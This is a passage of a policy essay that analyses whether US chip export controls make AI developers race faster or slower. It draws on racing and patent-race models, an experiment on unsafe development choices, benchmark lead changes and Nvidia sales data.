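- r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion by which a payoff loses value for each month the firm waits.
- Π is the prize, the extra value that goes to the firm that wins commercial leadership.
- B is what each firm is worth at the end even without the prize, provided there is no catastrophe.
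- κ (kappa) is the contest sensitivity, which measures how much a head start helps. Each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by exp(κ).

The formula comes from asking what a firm loses and gains by finishing a month earlier when all firms are level.

1. Going faster raises the hazard from the firm's own models by V. Gan assumes that each firm is responsible for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so total hazard rises by V/N. A catastrophe would cost the firm everything, so its expected payoff falls by the same proportion.
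2. The firm waits one month less, which raises its expected payoff by r.
3. Its chance of the prize was 1/N, and the head start adds about κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by Π gives the gain. As a proportion of the firm's expected payoff of Π/N + B, the gain is κ(N − 1)Π / [N(Π + NB)].
4. The firm stops speeding up when the loss in the first step equals the gains in the second and third. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle.

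Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% a month and Π at three times B. For three firms, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 3/6, or about 8.3% a month. For two firms it is 0.5% + 7.5% × 3/5, or 5.0%, and for four it is 1.0% + 7.5% × 3 × 3/7, or about 10.6%.

If a rule sets the same research share for every firm, the hurdle is only r. All firms finish together, so speed doesn't improve any firm's chance of winning the prize, and the firms together take into account all the hazard they create.

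| | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing firms | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing firms | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing firms | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of firms in the second row come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing firms spend 50% of their compute on research and chose κ so that the model gives this figure for three firms. Only the other rows are therefore results of the model. Gan also assumed that compute doubles every six months and that safety research gets 5% of it.

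The results depend on how dangerous the takeoff is assumed to be. If Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe for three racing firms, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If he starts below about 12%, no value of κ makes three firms choose 50% research. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, so someone who agrees with the typical researcher can't use this version of the model.

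Gan also leaves customer income out of firms' goals. A firm that spends 95% of its compute on capability research and 5% on safety has no compute left to serve customers. Frontier developers need customer income to buy chips, so the jump from three firms to four is probably too large.

### When a departing firm takes its danger with it

The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same for two firms as for four, so when one firm leaves, the remaining firms' models become more dangerous. Gan made this assumption to isolate how the number of firms affects incentives, but it is an odd way to describe a real firm's exit.

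Gan also worked out a version where each firm's hazard is fixed at one third of the industry's total hazard in the three-firm case. The hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB), which is about 7.5% a month for two firms, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four, so a fourth firm now makes each of the others slightly more willing to wait. Total risk still rises with every added firm up to five in Gan's calculations, because each one brings its own dangerous models.

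This version better fits a firm that loses its chips and drops out. Gan's calculation for a case where one of three firms slows down alone gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. That firm cuts research to 0.06% of its compute, which puts it almost out of the race. The other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. About four fifths of the fall in cumulative hazard comes from the firm that slowed down, and the rest from its rivals' response.

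Removing a rival could reduce the risk even if critics are nearly right that the remaining developers would race as hard as before, because there would be one fewer developer where something could go wrong. This benefit is smaller if the rival was less dangerous than the leaders.

One firm's restraint achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about voluntary restraint, because in their model competitors also slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, nearly level rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too, but only if the prize, Π, is more than N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of firms. This is always true for two firms. For three, the prize must be more than three times B, and for four, more than eight times. Restraint is therefore more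 likely to spread when there are fewer firms, which supports premise 5.

In Gan's model, firms choose one research share and keep it for the whole period, so they can't see whether a rival slows down before deciding. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate.

### The prize and the shared hazard

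Apart from ordinary impatience, firms in Gan's model race because each wants the prize and because each counts only part of the danger it creates, ignoring the harm a catastrophe would do to its rivals. With three firms, the hurdle is 8.3% a month, of which the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points, the shared hazard for 0.5 and impatience for the rest.

The two causes strengthen each other, so the prize is a smaller part of the problem than those figures suggest. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If firms still competed for the prize but took into account all the danger from their own research, it would fall to 33%. Removing both causes would bring it to 6%. The prize therefore explains 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but 39% if it is removed second. When Gan starts from a 25% probability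 of catastrophe instead, the prize's share averages 44% across the two orders, so the shared hazard explains slightly more than half of the gap.

Removing a competitor weakens both causes a little, and other measures can do as much. The probability of catastrophe is 49% when three firms race for a prize worth a quarter of the total value at stake, compared with 53% when two firms race for a prize worth half of it. A windfall clause would make the prize smaller, as would anything that lets customers switch easily to a better model released later.

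Publishing everything would remove both causes, according to Gan. If every firm released its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so speed wouldn't help anyone win the prize. Each firm's research would also advance every other firm's models. The extra danger a firm faced from speeding up would be in proportion to what it gained, and the firms would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule.

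This result seems to favour openness over a small, closed frontier, but it holds only if firms publish everything immediately. A firm that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, and one that keeps some research private can still use it to compete. Zhipu and Moonshot publish the weights of finished models, which reveals much less than publishing every finding immediately would. Published findings would also reach China, which the paper's model leaves out. The catastrophe in the paper's model is a loss of control, so it doesn't cover harm that people could do deliberately with widely available AI.

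Safety audits are a more familiar remedy. Gan tested what they might achieve by raising the share of compute that every firm uses for safety research from 5% to 25%. Racing firms responded by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which used all their remaining compute, because safer development gives a firm less reason to wait. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety research. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, won't slow the race.

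### What chip controls would change

Gan models only American firms, so strictly the controls don't change N. If we include Chinese developers anyway, the September 2026 data show five developers within six months of the frontier, two of them Chinese. Gan's baseline gives a probability of catastrophe of 81% for four or five firms and 75% for three. Removing both Chinese developers would lower it by six percentage points, and a common rule for the remaining three would lower it by another 69. No Chinese developers were within three months of the frontier, so removing them would make no difference under that cutoff.

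Even six points may be too many, because in these models all firms start as equals. Armstrong and colleagues' third case, in which all firms know one another's capabilities, shows how much differences in capability can matter. The winner's safety level there is the gap between the best firm's capability and the second-best firm's, divided by e. Suppose three firms have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3, and e is 0.5. The winner chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 80%. Removing the third firm leaves that probability unchanged, but removing the second widens the gap to 0.7, and the leader then chooses complete safety.

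In late 2026, an American firm was in second place, and Chinese developers were closer to the third firm's position. If this case applies, removing the Chinese developers wouldn't have made the leader more careful.

Followers have a better chance of winning in Gan's model than in the other one, which makes it more favorable to the controls. With κ at 7.5%, a firm six months behind two level rivals still has a 24% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if it were level, so the leaders have some reason to worry about it. But Gan didn't measure κ from real markets. A follower's importance depends on how easily it can overtake, and the two models rest on different assumptions about that.

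*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes another model, in which a leader competes with a laggard. The model comes from a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, and in one of its four outcomes the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the column, this outcome ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is cut. If so, convincing Beijing of the danger would do more for an American pause than another chip rule. The column barely explains why chips matter so little in the model, and a laggard with no chips couldn't sprint for long.

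Controls that don't remove Chinese developers from the frontier could also raise enmity between the two sides. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust between nations and sharing technology, and a chip embargo does the opposite. In their simplest case, a 20% rise in enmity would cancel the benefit of going from six firms to five. This is a reason to prefer either controls that push developers off the frontier or no controls at all, over controls that anger Beijing and leave China's best developers at the frontier.

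## Close competition between the leading firms

The distance between rivals can matter more than their number. A firm whose only rival is two weeks behind can lose its lead through a short delay, while a firm with five rivals, all two years behind, could stop for a year and still be ahead. Models that treat all competitors as equals can't capture this difference. Economists worked on the problem in the 1980s by studying patent races.

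### Patent races

In a patent race, the first firm to finish an invention gets a valuable patent and the others get nothing. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied when such a race stays competitive and when only one firm stays in it in their 1983 paper, *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In one of their models, two firms each need a certain number of steps to finish. In every period, a firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Both firms choose at the same time, so neither knows the other's current speed. If they finish at the same time, each has an even chance of getting the patent.

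Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8, two steps cost 20, and the leader has two steps left. The model then gives these choices:

| Follower's position | Leader | Follower | Expected spending by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Takes two steps | Takes two steps | 40 |
| One step behind | Takes two steps 33% of the time, otherwise one | Takes two steps 6% of the time, otherwise stops | 13 |
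| Two steps behind | Takes one step | Stops | 8 |

When two firms are level, both rush, because a firm that took one step while its rival took two would lose. Each can then expect 50 − 20 = 30. Each would get 34 if both took one step at a time, but neither can trust the other to do so.

A follower one step behind can catch up only if it rushes while the leader doesn't. Catching up is worth 30, and the leader takes a single step two thirds of the time, so rushing has an expected profit of ⅔ × 30 − 20 = 0. The follower is therefore indifferent between rushing and stopping, and usually stops. A follower two steps behind would still be behind after a successful rush, so it gives up. The leader then slows to the cheaper pace and takes two periods to finish instead of one.

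These results depend on whether a follower can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that if it never can, even a tiny lead may drive the follower out of the race. The follower has a reason to stay if it might get lucky at an early stage, or if it can make progress before the leader notices. A bigger prize makes tied firms start racing at full speed further from the finish, but has no effect on a rival two steps behind.

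Later models of the race included more randomness and gave similar results. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap shrinks. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro found that both firms speed up when the follower catches up.

Laboratory experiments provide some evidence that level rivals try hardest, but less evidence that followers give up. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people at random and found that average effort was highest when they were tied. Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's model in a 2002 paper also called *Racing with uncertainty* and found that leaders invested no more than followers unless the follower was far behind, and that a widening gap didn't move the race towards monopoly.

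### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 firms on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and treated industries with thinner profit margins as more competitive. Innovation rose with competition until margins were about 5% of sales after subtracting the cost of capital, near the middle of the sample, and then fell as competition increased further.

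Successful innovation can itself raise profits and make an industry look less competitive. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as the privatisations of the Thatcher years and the European single market. The curve kept the same shape. It also kept that shape when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, though that sample was much smaller and the result wasn't statistically significant.

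Aghion and colleagues' explanation uses two firms in each industry. Suppose the firm that is ahead earns 100, a firm that is behind earns nothing, and level firms earn 40 each because they avoid a price war. A level firm then gains 60 by pulling ahead. If a price war cuts the profits of level firms to zero, it gains 100. Aghion and colleagues call this stronger incentive to pull ahead the "escape-competition effect". But the price war also discourages a firm that is behind from catching up, because drawing level no longer earns it 40 and only gives it the chance to pull ahead later.

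In the model, a level firm innovates at the rate

√(h² + 2G) − h

where G is the profit it gains by pulling ahead and h is the rate at which a laggard catches up just by copying. If there is no copying, raising G from 60 to 100 makes level firms innovate 29% faster. The matching formula for laggards gives a drop of 16%.

The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how often firms are level. When competition is weak, laggards have good reason to catch up and level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries are level and more competition makes them innovate faster. When competition is already fierce, most industries have a clear leader, and more competition mainly discourages laggards. The British data fit this fairly well. Industries whose firms were close in productivity innovated more at every level of competition, and the curve relating their innovation to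 competition was steeper.

This study measures competition by how thin profit margins are. Two firms can produce thin margins as easily as ten, so the study doesn't show how removing a firm would change innovation. Aghion and colleagues also treat faster innovation as a benefit, but people who want to slow AI down would consider it a harm.

### Which assumptions fit AI developers

Fast copying fits AI well, since the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, and infers that a company whose models stopped improving would struggle to keep its market advantage.

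According to Aghion and colleagues' formulas, if copying is fast enough, innovation keeps rising with competition instead of eventually falling. Laggards then catch up whether or not they try, so discouraging them does little harm. This suggests that closer competition speeds up AI development. But copying also shortens every lead, which reduces the reward for taking one.

Their model describes leading AI developers poorly. For simplicity, it assumes that a leader can be at most one step ahead, so a leader gains nothing from further research and does none. No leading AI developer has stopped research because it was ahead.

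AI developers also face different costs from the firms in the model, which pay for research as they go and can do as little as they like. An AI developer needs data centres before it can train a frontier model, and the OECD lists high fixed costs and sunk costs (ones a firm can't recover) among the features of this market. A developer that has already paid for its chips saves less by dropping out, so it may keep racing longer than the theory predicts. But if it falls behind, investors may refuse to pay for its next data centre, and it could drop out suddenly.

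A patent race ends with a single winner, whereas AI developers in second or third place still have paying customers. Competition among them should therefore be less intense than a patent race, unless they expect one company to win decisively, for example because the first to automate AI research might gain a permanent lead.

These models predict how hard firms work, but they don't include safety. Harder work adds to the danger only if it leads firms to take fewer precautions, or if fast progress is itself dangerous.

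### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks. Patent-race theory predicts hard competition when followers can overtake the leader, as they can here.

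These figures count models, so they include cases where a company beat its own record. In Epoch AI's scores from June 2026, OpenAI had held the record since the previous December with four successive models. The lead therefore passes between companies less often than the seven-week figure suggests.

OpenAI kept releasing better models, whereas the leader in a patent race would slow down if its rival were far behind. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored within 0.3 points of each other. OpenAI beat its own record four weeks later, and again seven weeks after that.

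In June, OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 on this index and Anthropic's scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. In Epoch AI's September data, the order of the two models was reversed. Google's best model scored 155.1, closer to Alibaba's 153.2 than to either of the leaders. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so Google was roughly five months behind OpenAI.

Google caught up by the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 less than three months later, in late November. Between those releases, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. The two indexes use different tests, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held first place on at least one of them between June and November. It is reasonable to call the three companies close rivals, even if they were rarely all level on the same day.

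### An experiment on falling behind

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play rival technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Players also earned more in a round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

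Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate gambling task would show who took more risks in the race, but neither prediction held. The 10% group differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a fairly small effect. The researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the difference may partly reflect who took part.

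The strongest other pattern was that participants copied their opponents. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Participants who began with Unsafe also chose it more often later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26% in one version of the analysis and by 21% in another, though the second result wasn't statistically significant. But after a round in which both chose Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

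These findings are exploratory, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, and they need testing on new participants. Even the copying effect is smaller in the type of analysis they had planned in advance, where an opponent's Unsafe choice raises the odds that a player also chooses Unsafe by about a third, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. That analysis accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, which can look like copying.

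The experiment also can't show whether the number of rivals matters, because each player had exactly one. A player's Unsafe choices never caused a disaster for the other, and a player who was behind saved nothing by giving up. In a real race, a lagging company can save billions by quitting. The results are most relevant to a follower that has decided to stay in the race, and they tentatively suggest that it may take more risks than a leader that has been careful so far.

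### A rival six months behind

Suppose three American companies are equally advanced and the nearest Chinese developer is six months behind. An American company that pauses for three months will probably fall behind another American company but stay ahead of the Chinese one. The pressure on it therefore comes mainly from the other two American companies. In the patent-race example, level firms already go at full speed, and a distant follower has no effect on them. This result is the best theoretical support for the view that the remaining companies would race as hard as before if export controls removed the Chinese developers.

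This conclusion has two caveats. First, a company this far behind can still take the lead, as Google did when it went from about five months behind to first place within half a year. A Chinese developer short of chips would find the same jump much harder, however, because Google has more AI compute than any other company. Second, a follower can put pressure on the leaders without overtaking them. If it publishes a good model that anyone can run cheaply, the leaders earn less from their older models and have more reason to release new ones.

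Supporters of the controls can reply that the Chinese developer is six months behind partly because of them. With enough chips, one or two Chinese companies might be level with the Americans. On the patent-race model, this wouldn't make the Americans much faster, since they are already racing each other, but it would make the race much harder to stop. If Congress limited the speed of training, no American company would lose its place to another, but a Chinese company that was level with them could take the lead within weeks. That would give American companies a strong argument against the law, and Congress would probably listen.

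I find this reply convincing as far as it goes.

Chip export controls are valuable mainly as preparation for a law, because the American companies will still be competing with each other until Washington passes one.

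## How the controls change the speed of the firms that remain

Until Congress passes such a law, the controls may make the American companies faster or slower. The companies could get chips that would have gone to China, or hurry because they expect their lead to fade. They could also feel safer taking their time.

### Chips that go to another buyer

Nvidia can sell only as many chips as its suppliers can make. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Nvidia's data-centre sales reached $107.6 billion between August and October 2026, and that demand still exceeded supply. A year earlier, Nvidia (2025) had described its cloud chips as "sold out". When demand exceeds supply, a chip that can't go to China goes to another customer.

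That customer is often a frontier developer or a company that rents chips to one. More than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales went to the largest cloud companies. Nvidia is also providing $105 billion in credit support for a campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) pointed out that extra Chinese demand competes directly with existing customers and could let Nvidia charge more. With less Chinese demand, American developers should find chips cheaper and easier to get.

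The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output* relays a March 2026 Financial Times report in which two unnamed people said Nvidia had made such a switch, moving capacity at TSMC from H200s for China to its newest product, Vera Rubin. All About Industries' *Nvidia reportedly halts production of AI chips for China* cites a person familiar with the plans, who blamed uncertainty over China and a shortage of the more advanced products. The switch apparently wasn't complete or permanent, since Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation between August and October. Those sales were only about 2% of its data-centre total, so the halt to these shipments in November freed little supply for other buyers.

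The November rule on rented chips could redirect many more chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might cut Nvidia's data-centre sales by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule wouldn't reduce revenue, because Nvidia had a backlog of orders. If Jefferies is right about the lost orders and Kress is right about the backlog, other customers will take all of those chips.

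Nvidia's sales and forecasts imply data-centre revenue of about $690 billion in its next financial year. The redirected chips would account for 6% to 9% of that, so the other customers would get 7% to 10% more than they otherwise would. If a frontier developer's compute rises by the same proportion, its head start would be roughly two and a half to three and a half weeks, based on the earlier formula for turning a compute ratio into months and again using Amodei's guess of four.

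The gain is larger if frontier developers get all of the redirected chips. If they would otherwise have bought a third of what the remaining customers bought, their purchases rise by 20% to 30%, and the head start is seven to ten weeks. Both results are somewhat too high, because developers also use older chips, whose number doesn't change. If the redirected share stays constant, American developers stay a few weeks ahead of where they would have been, rather than gaining the same amount again every year.

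This part of the objection is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect looks modest. Nvidia expects its total revenue to grow by 75% next year, and that growth will speed up American developers far more than the chips China loses.

### The GAIN AI Act

Some members of Congress wanted to make sure that the chips went to Americans. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have given US buyers a right of first refusal, meaning a chance to buy the chips before a company in China or another restricted country could have them. To get an export licence for advanced data-centre chips, a seller would have had to:

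1. Publish a notice and give US buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips.
2. Give preference to any US buyer that wanted some or all of them and took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
3. Certify that it had no backlog of US orders for the same or comparable chips, and could foresee none resulting from the export over the next 12 months.
4. Certify that it wasn't offering foreign buyers a better price or better terms.

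The Commerce Department would have had to refuse a licence to any seller without these certificates. While American demand exceeds supply, the backlog condition is close to a ban. If supply caught up, the bill would allow sales that a flat ban would stop.

The bill would also have barred officials from choosing between US buyers, so a laboratory racing to build a more dangerous model would have had the same right to the chips as a hospital. The Atlantic Council noted in December 2025 that research universities were struggling to get chips. The bill was meant to put American customers first; one meant to make AI safer could have reserved some of the withheld chips for universities or for safety research. The American Conservative, which supported the bill, wanted America to dominate AI and hoped the technology would greatly speed up technological progress and economic growth, goals that would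 make the redirected supply a benefit.

Opponents worried about chip companies' sales abroad. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the certificates would damage the global market for American chips, and CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill covered even older processors. These are reasonable commercial objections, but they don't address whether American laboratories would go faster.

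The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Congress removed it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales kept a weaker form of the measure by requiring exporters to certify that US customers would lose no supply, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. If exporters meet that condition strictly, stopping H200 sales to China would not increase the supply to US customers.

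In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to put a stricter bill from the same senator, Jim Banks, into the new defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling China Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress still had to pass it. At a hearing that week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the best chips should go to American companies, and Banks reminded him how hard Nvidia had fought the earlier bill.

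### When withheld chips don't speed up American developers

Chipmakers build factories for the demand they expect. If Nvidia's suppliers would have expanded to serve China as well, the controls prevent some chips from being made. If that applies to half of the withheld chips, the head start in the calculation above falls by roughly half. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026, so supply does respond to demand. But new capacity takes time to build, and suppliers may have no spare capacity for the next year or so. Redirection should therefore be strongest soon after the controls tighten, and weaker later.

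American developers may also lack the electricity to run more chips. A company with no spare power gains little from extra chips, though it can still replace old ones with chips that do more work for the same electricity. Kress's statement about demand suggests that chips were still scarce in November 2026, but it doesn't rule out a shortage of power, because customers can order chips long before a data centre is ready. China, which generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024, would find it easier to power additional chips.

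Some withheld chips are of little use to American developers. The April 2025 restriction left Nvidia with a stock of H20s, which it had designed for China. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reported that in August, Nvidia expected to sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth in one quarter if sales to China resumed, mostly from existing stock. Chips can also get stuck on the way to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that in November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nobody was training a model on these chips, which have about as much computing power as 600,000 H100s.

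The controls could even slow the frontier by reducing the sales that pay for American companies' research. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* makes this argument about chip companies and the makers of chipmaking equipment. The argument isn't convincing for Nvidia, which made a profit of $65.3 billion in one quarter with almost no Chinese sales. It is more plausible for equipment makers, which depend more on China.

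Redirection is clearest with rented chips. A data centre in Malaysia that loses a Chinese customer because of the November rule still has its chips and power supply, and can offer them to an American developer without waiting for a factory to produce anything.

### A lead that may not last

A company might also race harder because it expects China's shortage of chips to end. If the first company to reach some level of AI wins for good, it makes sense to get there while its rivals are still short of compute.

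At least one executive seems to have thought this way. Mallaby (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, recalled a conversation from two or three years earlier with the head of a major laboratory, who didn't mind if the controls leaked eventually because they only had to slow China for three or four years "and we're done". The remark shows that someone who supported the controls could see them as a way to win a short race. However, it is second-hand and anonymous, and it doesn't show that the laboratory trained any model sooner because of the controls.

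Analysts disagree about whether the window is closing. Triolo argues that the controls have sped up China's development of its own chips, which would mean they are shortening the lead they were supposed to protect. Chris McGuire, who worked on the original controls, told Mallaby that the gap in chips is widening. He estimated that Huawei's best chip had about a fifth of the performance of Nvidia's best and, based on Huawei's own plans, expected that to fall to one seventeenth in two years. He thought China might not have enough compute at home by 2027 or 2028 for a frontier training run of reasonable length. If he is right, American companies have more time each year and no longer have this reason to hurry.

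Changes in US policy make any lead less certain. A company that made plans in November 2025 based on China's lack of chips would have seen the president approve H200 sales a month later. The AI Overwatch Act would make the ban on better chips harder to reverse, but its guaranteed term is only 18 months. A company that expects the next president or Congress to let the ban lapse has a reason to move quickly before it does. Permanent rules with stable enforcement would weaken that reason.

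Even a shrinking lead doesn't necessarily favour speed. Suppose an American company is 12 months ahead, and its lead shrinks by half a month every month while it works at full speed. A six-month pause now would use up nine months of the lead and leave three. If the company waits a year, its lead will be six months, and the same pause will leave it three months behind. For a company that wants to use its lead for safety work, a shrinking lead is a reason to pause early. It is a reason to hurry only if the company thinks it can reach a finish line before the lead runs out.

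Mallaby doubts that there is such a finish line. Even if AI improves itself quickly, companies still have to fit it into workplaces, protect customers' data and negotiate contracts, so a rival a few months behind could narrow the gap by deploying its models faster. McGuire replied that the Biden administration had wanted the largest possible lead whether or not there was a finish line. That position is compatible with slow progress at the frontier but gives no reason to choose it, because a government that always wants a larger lead will be reluctant to give up any of it.

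### China as an argument against domestic rules

In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump described a race with adversaries and claimed that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, praised measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The Treasury said the following month that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins, and was arguing at the time that a smart president was the only restraint AI needed.

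Both supporters and opponents of chip controls cite the rivalry with China. In January 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block exports of powerful chips. The committee's Republican chairman said he supported the bill because AI would decide the future of warfare. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post claiming that the bill would weaken Trump's position against China.

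The controls probably make it easier to argue against slowing American AI companies. A government that denies China chips has to explain why, and the usual explanation is that AI will decide who has military power. Voters who accept that have a reason to oppose anything that slows those companies. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, and they worry that talk of a race could provoke one.

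The controls may also make China less willing to slow down. Mallaby suggested that Washington had to choose in 2022 between treating China as the enemy and recruiting it to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire answered that Beijing wouldn't have cooperated in good faith, because it sees arms control as something the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union. Mallaby, who had recently visited China, found its researchers and executives much more interested in keeping AI under human control than McGuire's account suggests. If McGuire is right, the controls have prevented little cooperation, but if Mallaby is, they have made the Treasury's claim about China more accurate than it would otherwise have been.

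The argument would still be stronger if the gap were narrower, since a Chinese developer that was level with the American ones could take the lead during a pause. In September 2026, the nearest Chinese developer was almost six months behind, so the American developers would probably have kept their lead through a three-month pause. The Treasury ruled out a pause anyway.

People can also make the argument with almost any gap between the two countries. They can say that America can't afford to slow down because China is close, or that it mustn't waste its lead because China is behind. Trump used the second version in September, when he boasted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. The argument doesn't depend on export controls, either. Mallaby recalls similar ones from the 2000s, when American opponents of action on climate change pointed to China's new coal plants.

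On balance, the controls seem to weaken the argument that competition with China rules out a slowdown, though they make it a better slogan. Keeping Chinese developers further behind helps win support for a slowdown from politicians who care how large the gap is, but it won't help much with the others.

### Less pressure from behind

The strongest reply to the objection is that a company can delay without being overtaken if its closest follower is far behind. This applies mainly when the other American companies are delaying too.

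The best evidence for this reply would be a company that postponed a model and cited its lead over China as a reason. Two delays from 2026 are weaker evidence, because security problems caused both. The Commerce Department kept Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks in June, when Chinese models were close behind American ones by some measures. The government evidently didn't need a comfortable lead to accept a short interruption. Followers can delay too, as Zhipu did with the weights of GLM-5.3.

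These cases involved access to finished models, and training could continue in the meantime. A company would lose more of its lead by stopping training for six months, so the size of that lead should matter more. A board might ask how far behind Chinese developers are before agreeing to stop. But it could also take a large lead as proof that its strategy is working, and keep training.

### Policy changes and the pace of the frontier

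If the controls made American companies much faster or slower, spending and releases might change after each policy reversal. The table lists four policy changes alongside Nvidia's revenue, a rough measure of worldwide spending on AI chips, and some of the main US releases. The revenue figures come from Nvidia, Observer, Tom's Hardware and The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*, and some are calculated from growth rates.

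| Nvidia's quarter | Change in US chip policy | Nvidia's revenue | Growth per quarter | US releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | Tighter: H20 needs a licence (April) | $44 billion | | |
| May to July 2025 | Looser: H20 licences promised (July) | $47 billion | 6% | |
| August to October 2025 | | $57 billion | 22% | GPT-5 |
| February to April 2026 | Looser: H200 sales approved (the previous December) | $81 billion | 19%, average of two quarters | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
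| May to July 2026 | | $97 billion | 19% | Claude Fable 5 |
| August to October 2026 | | $116 billion | 20% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
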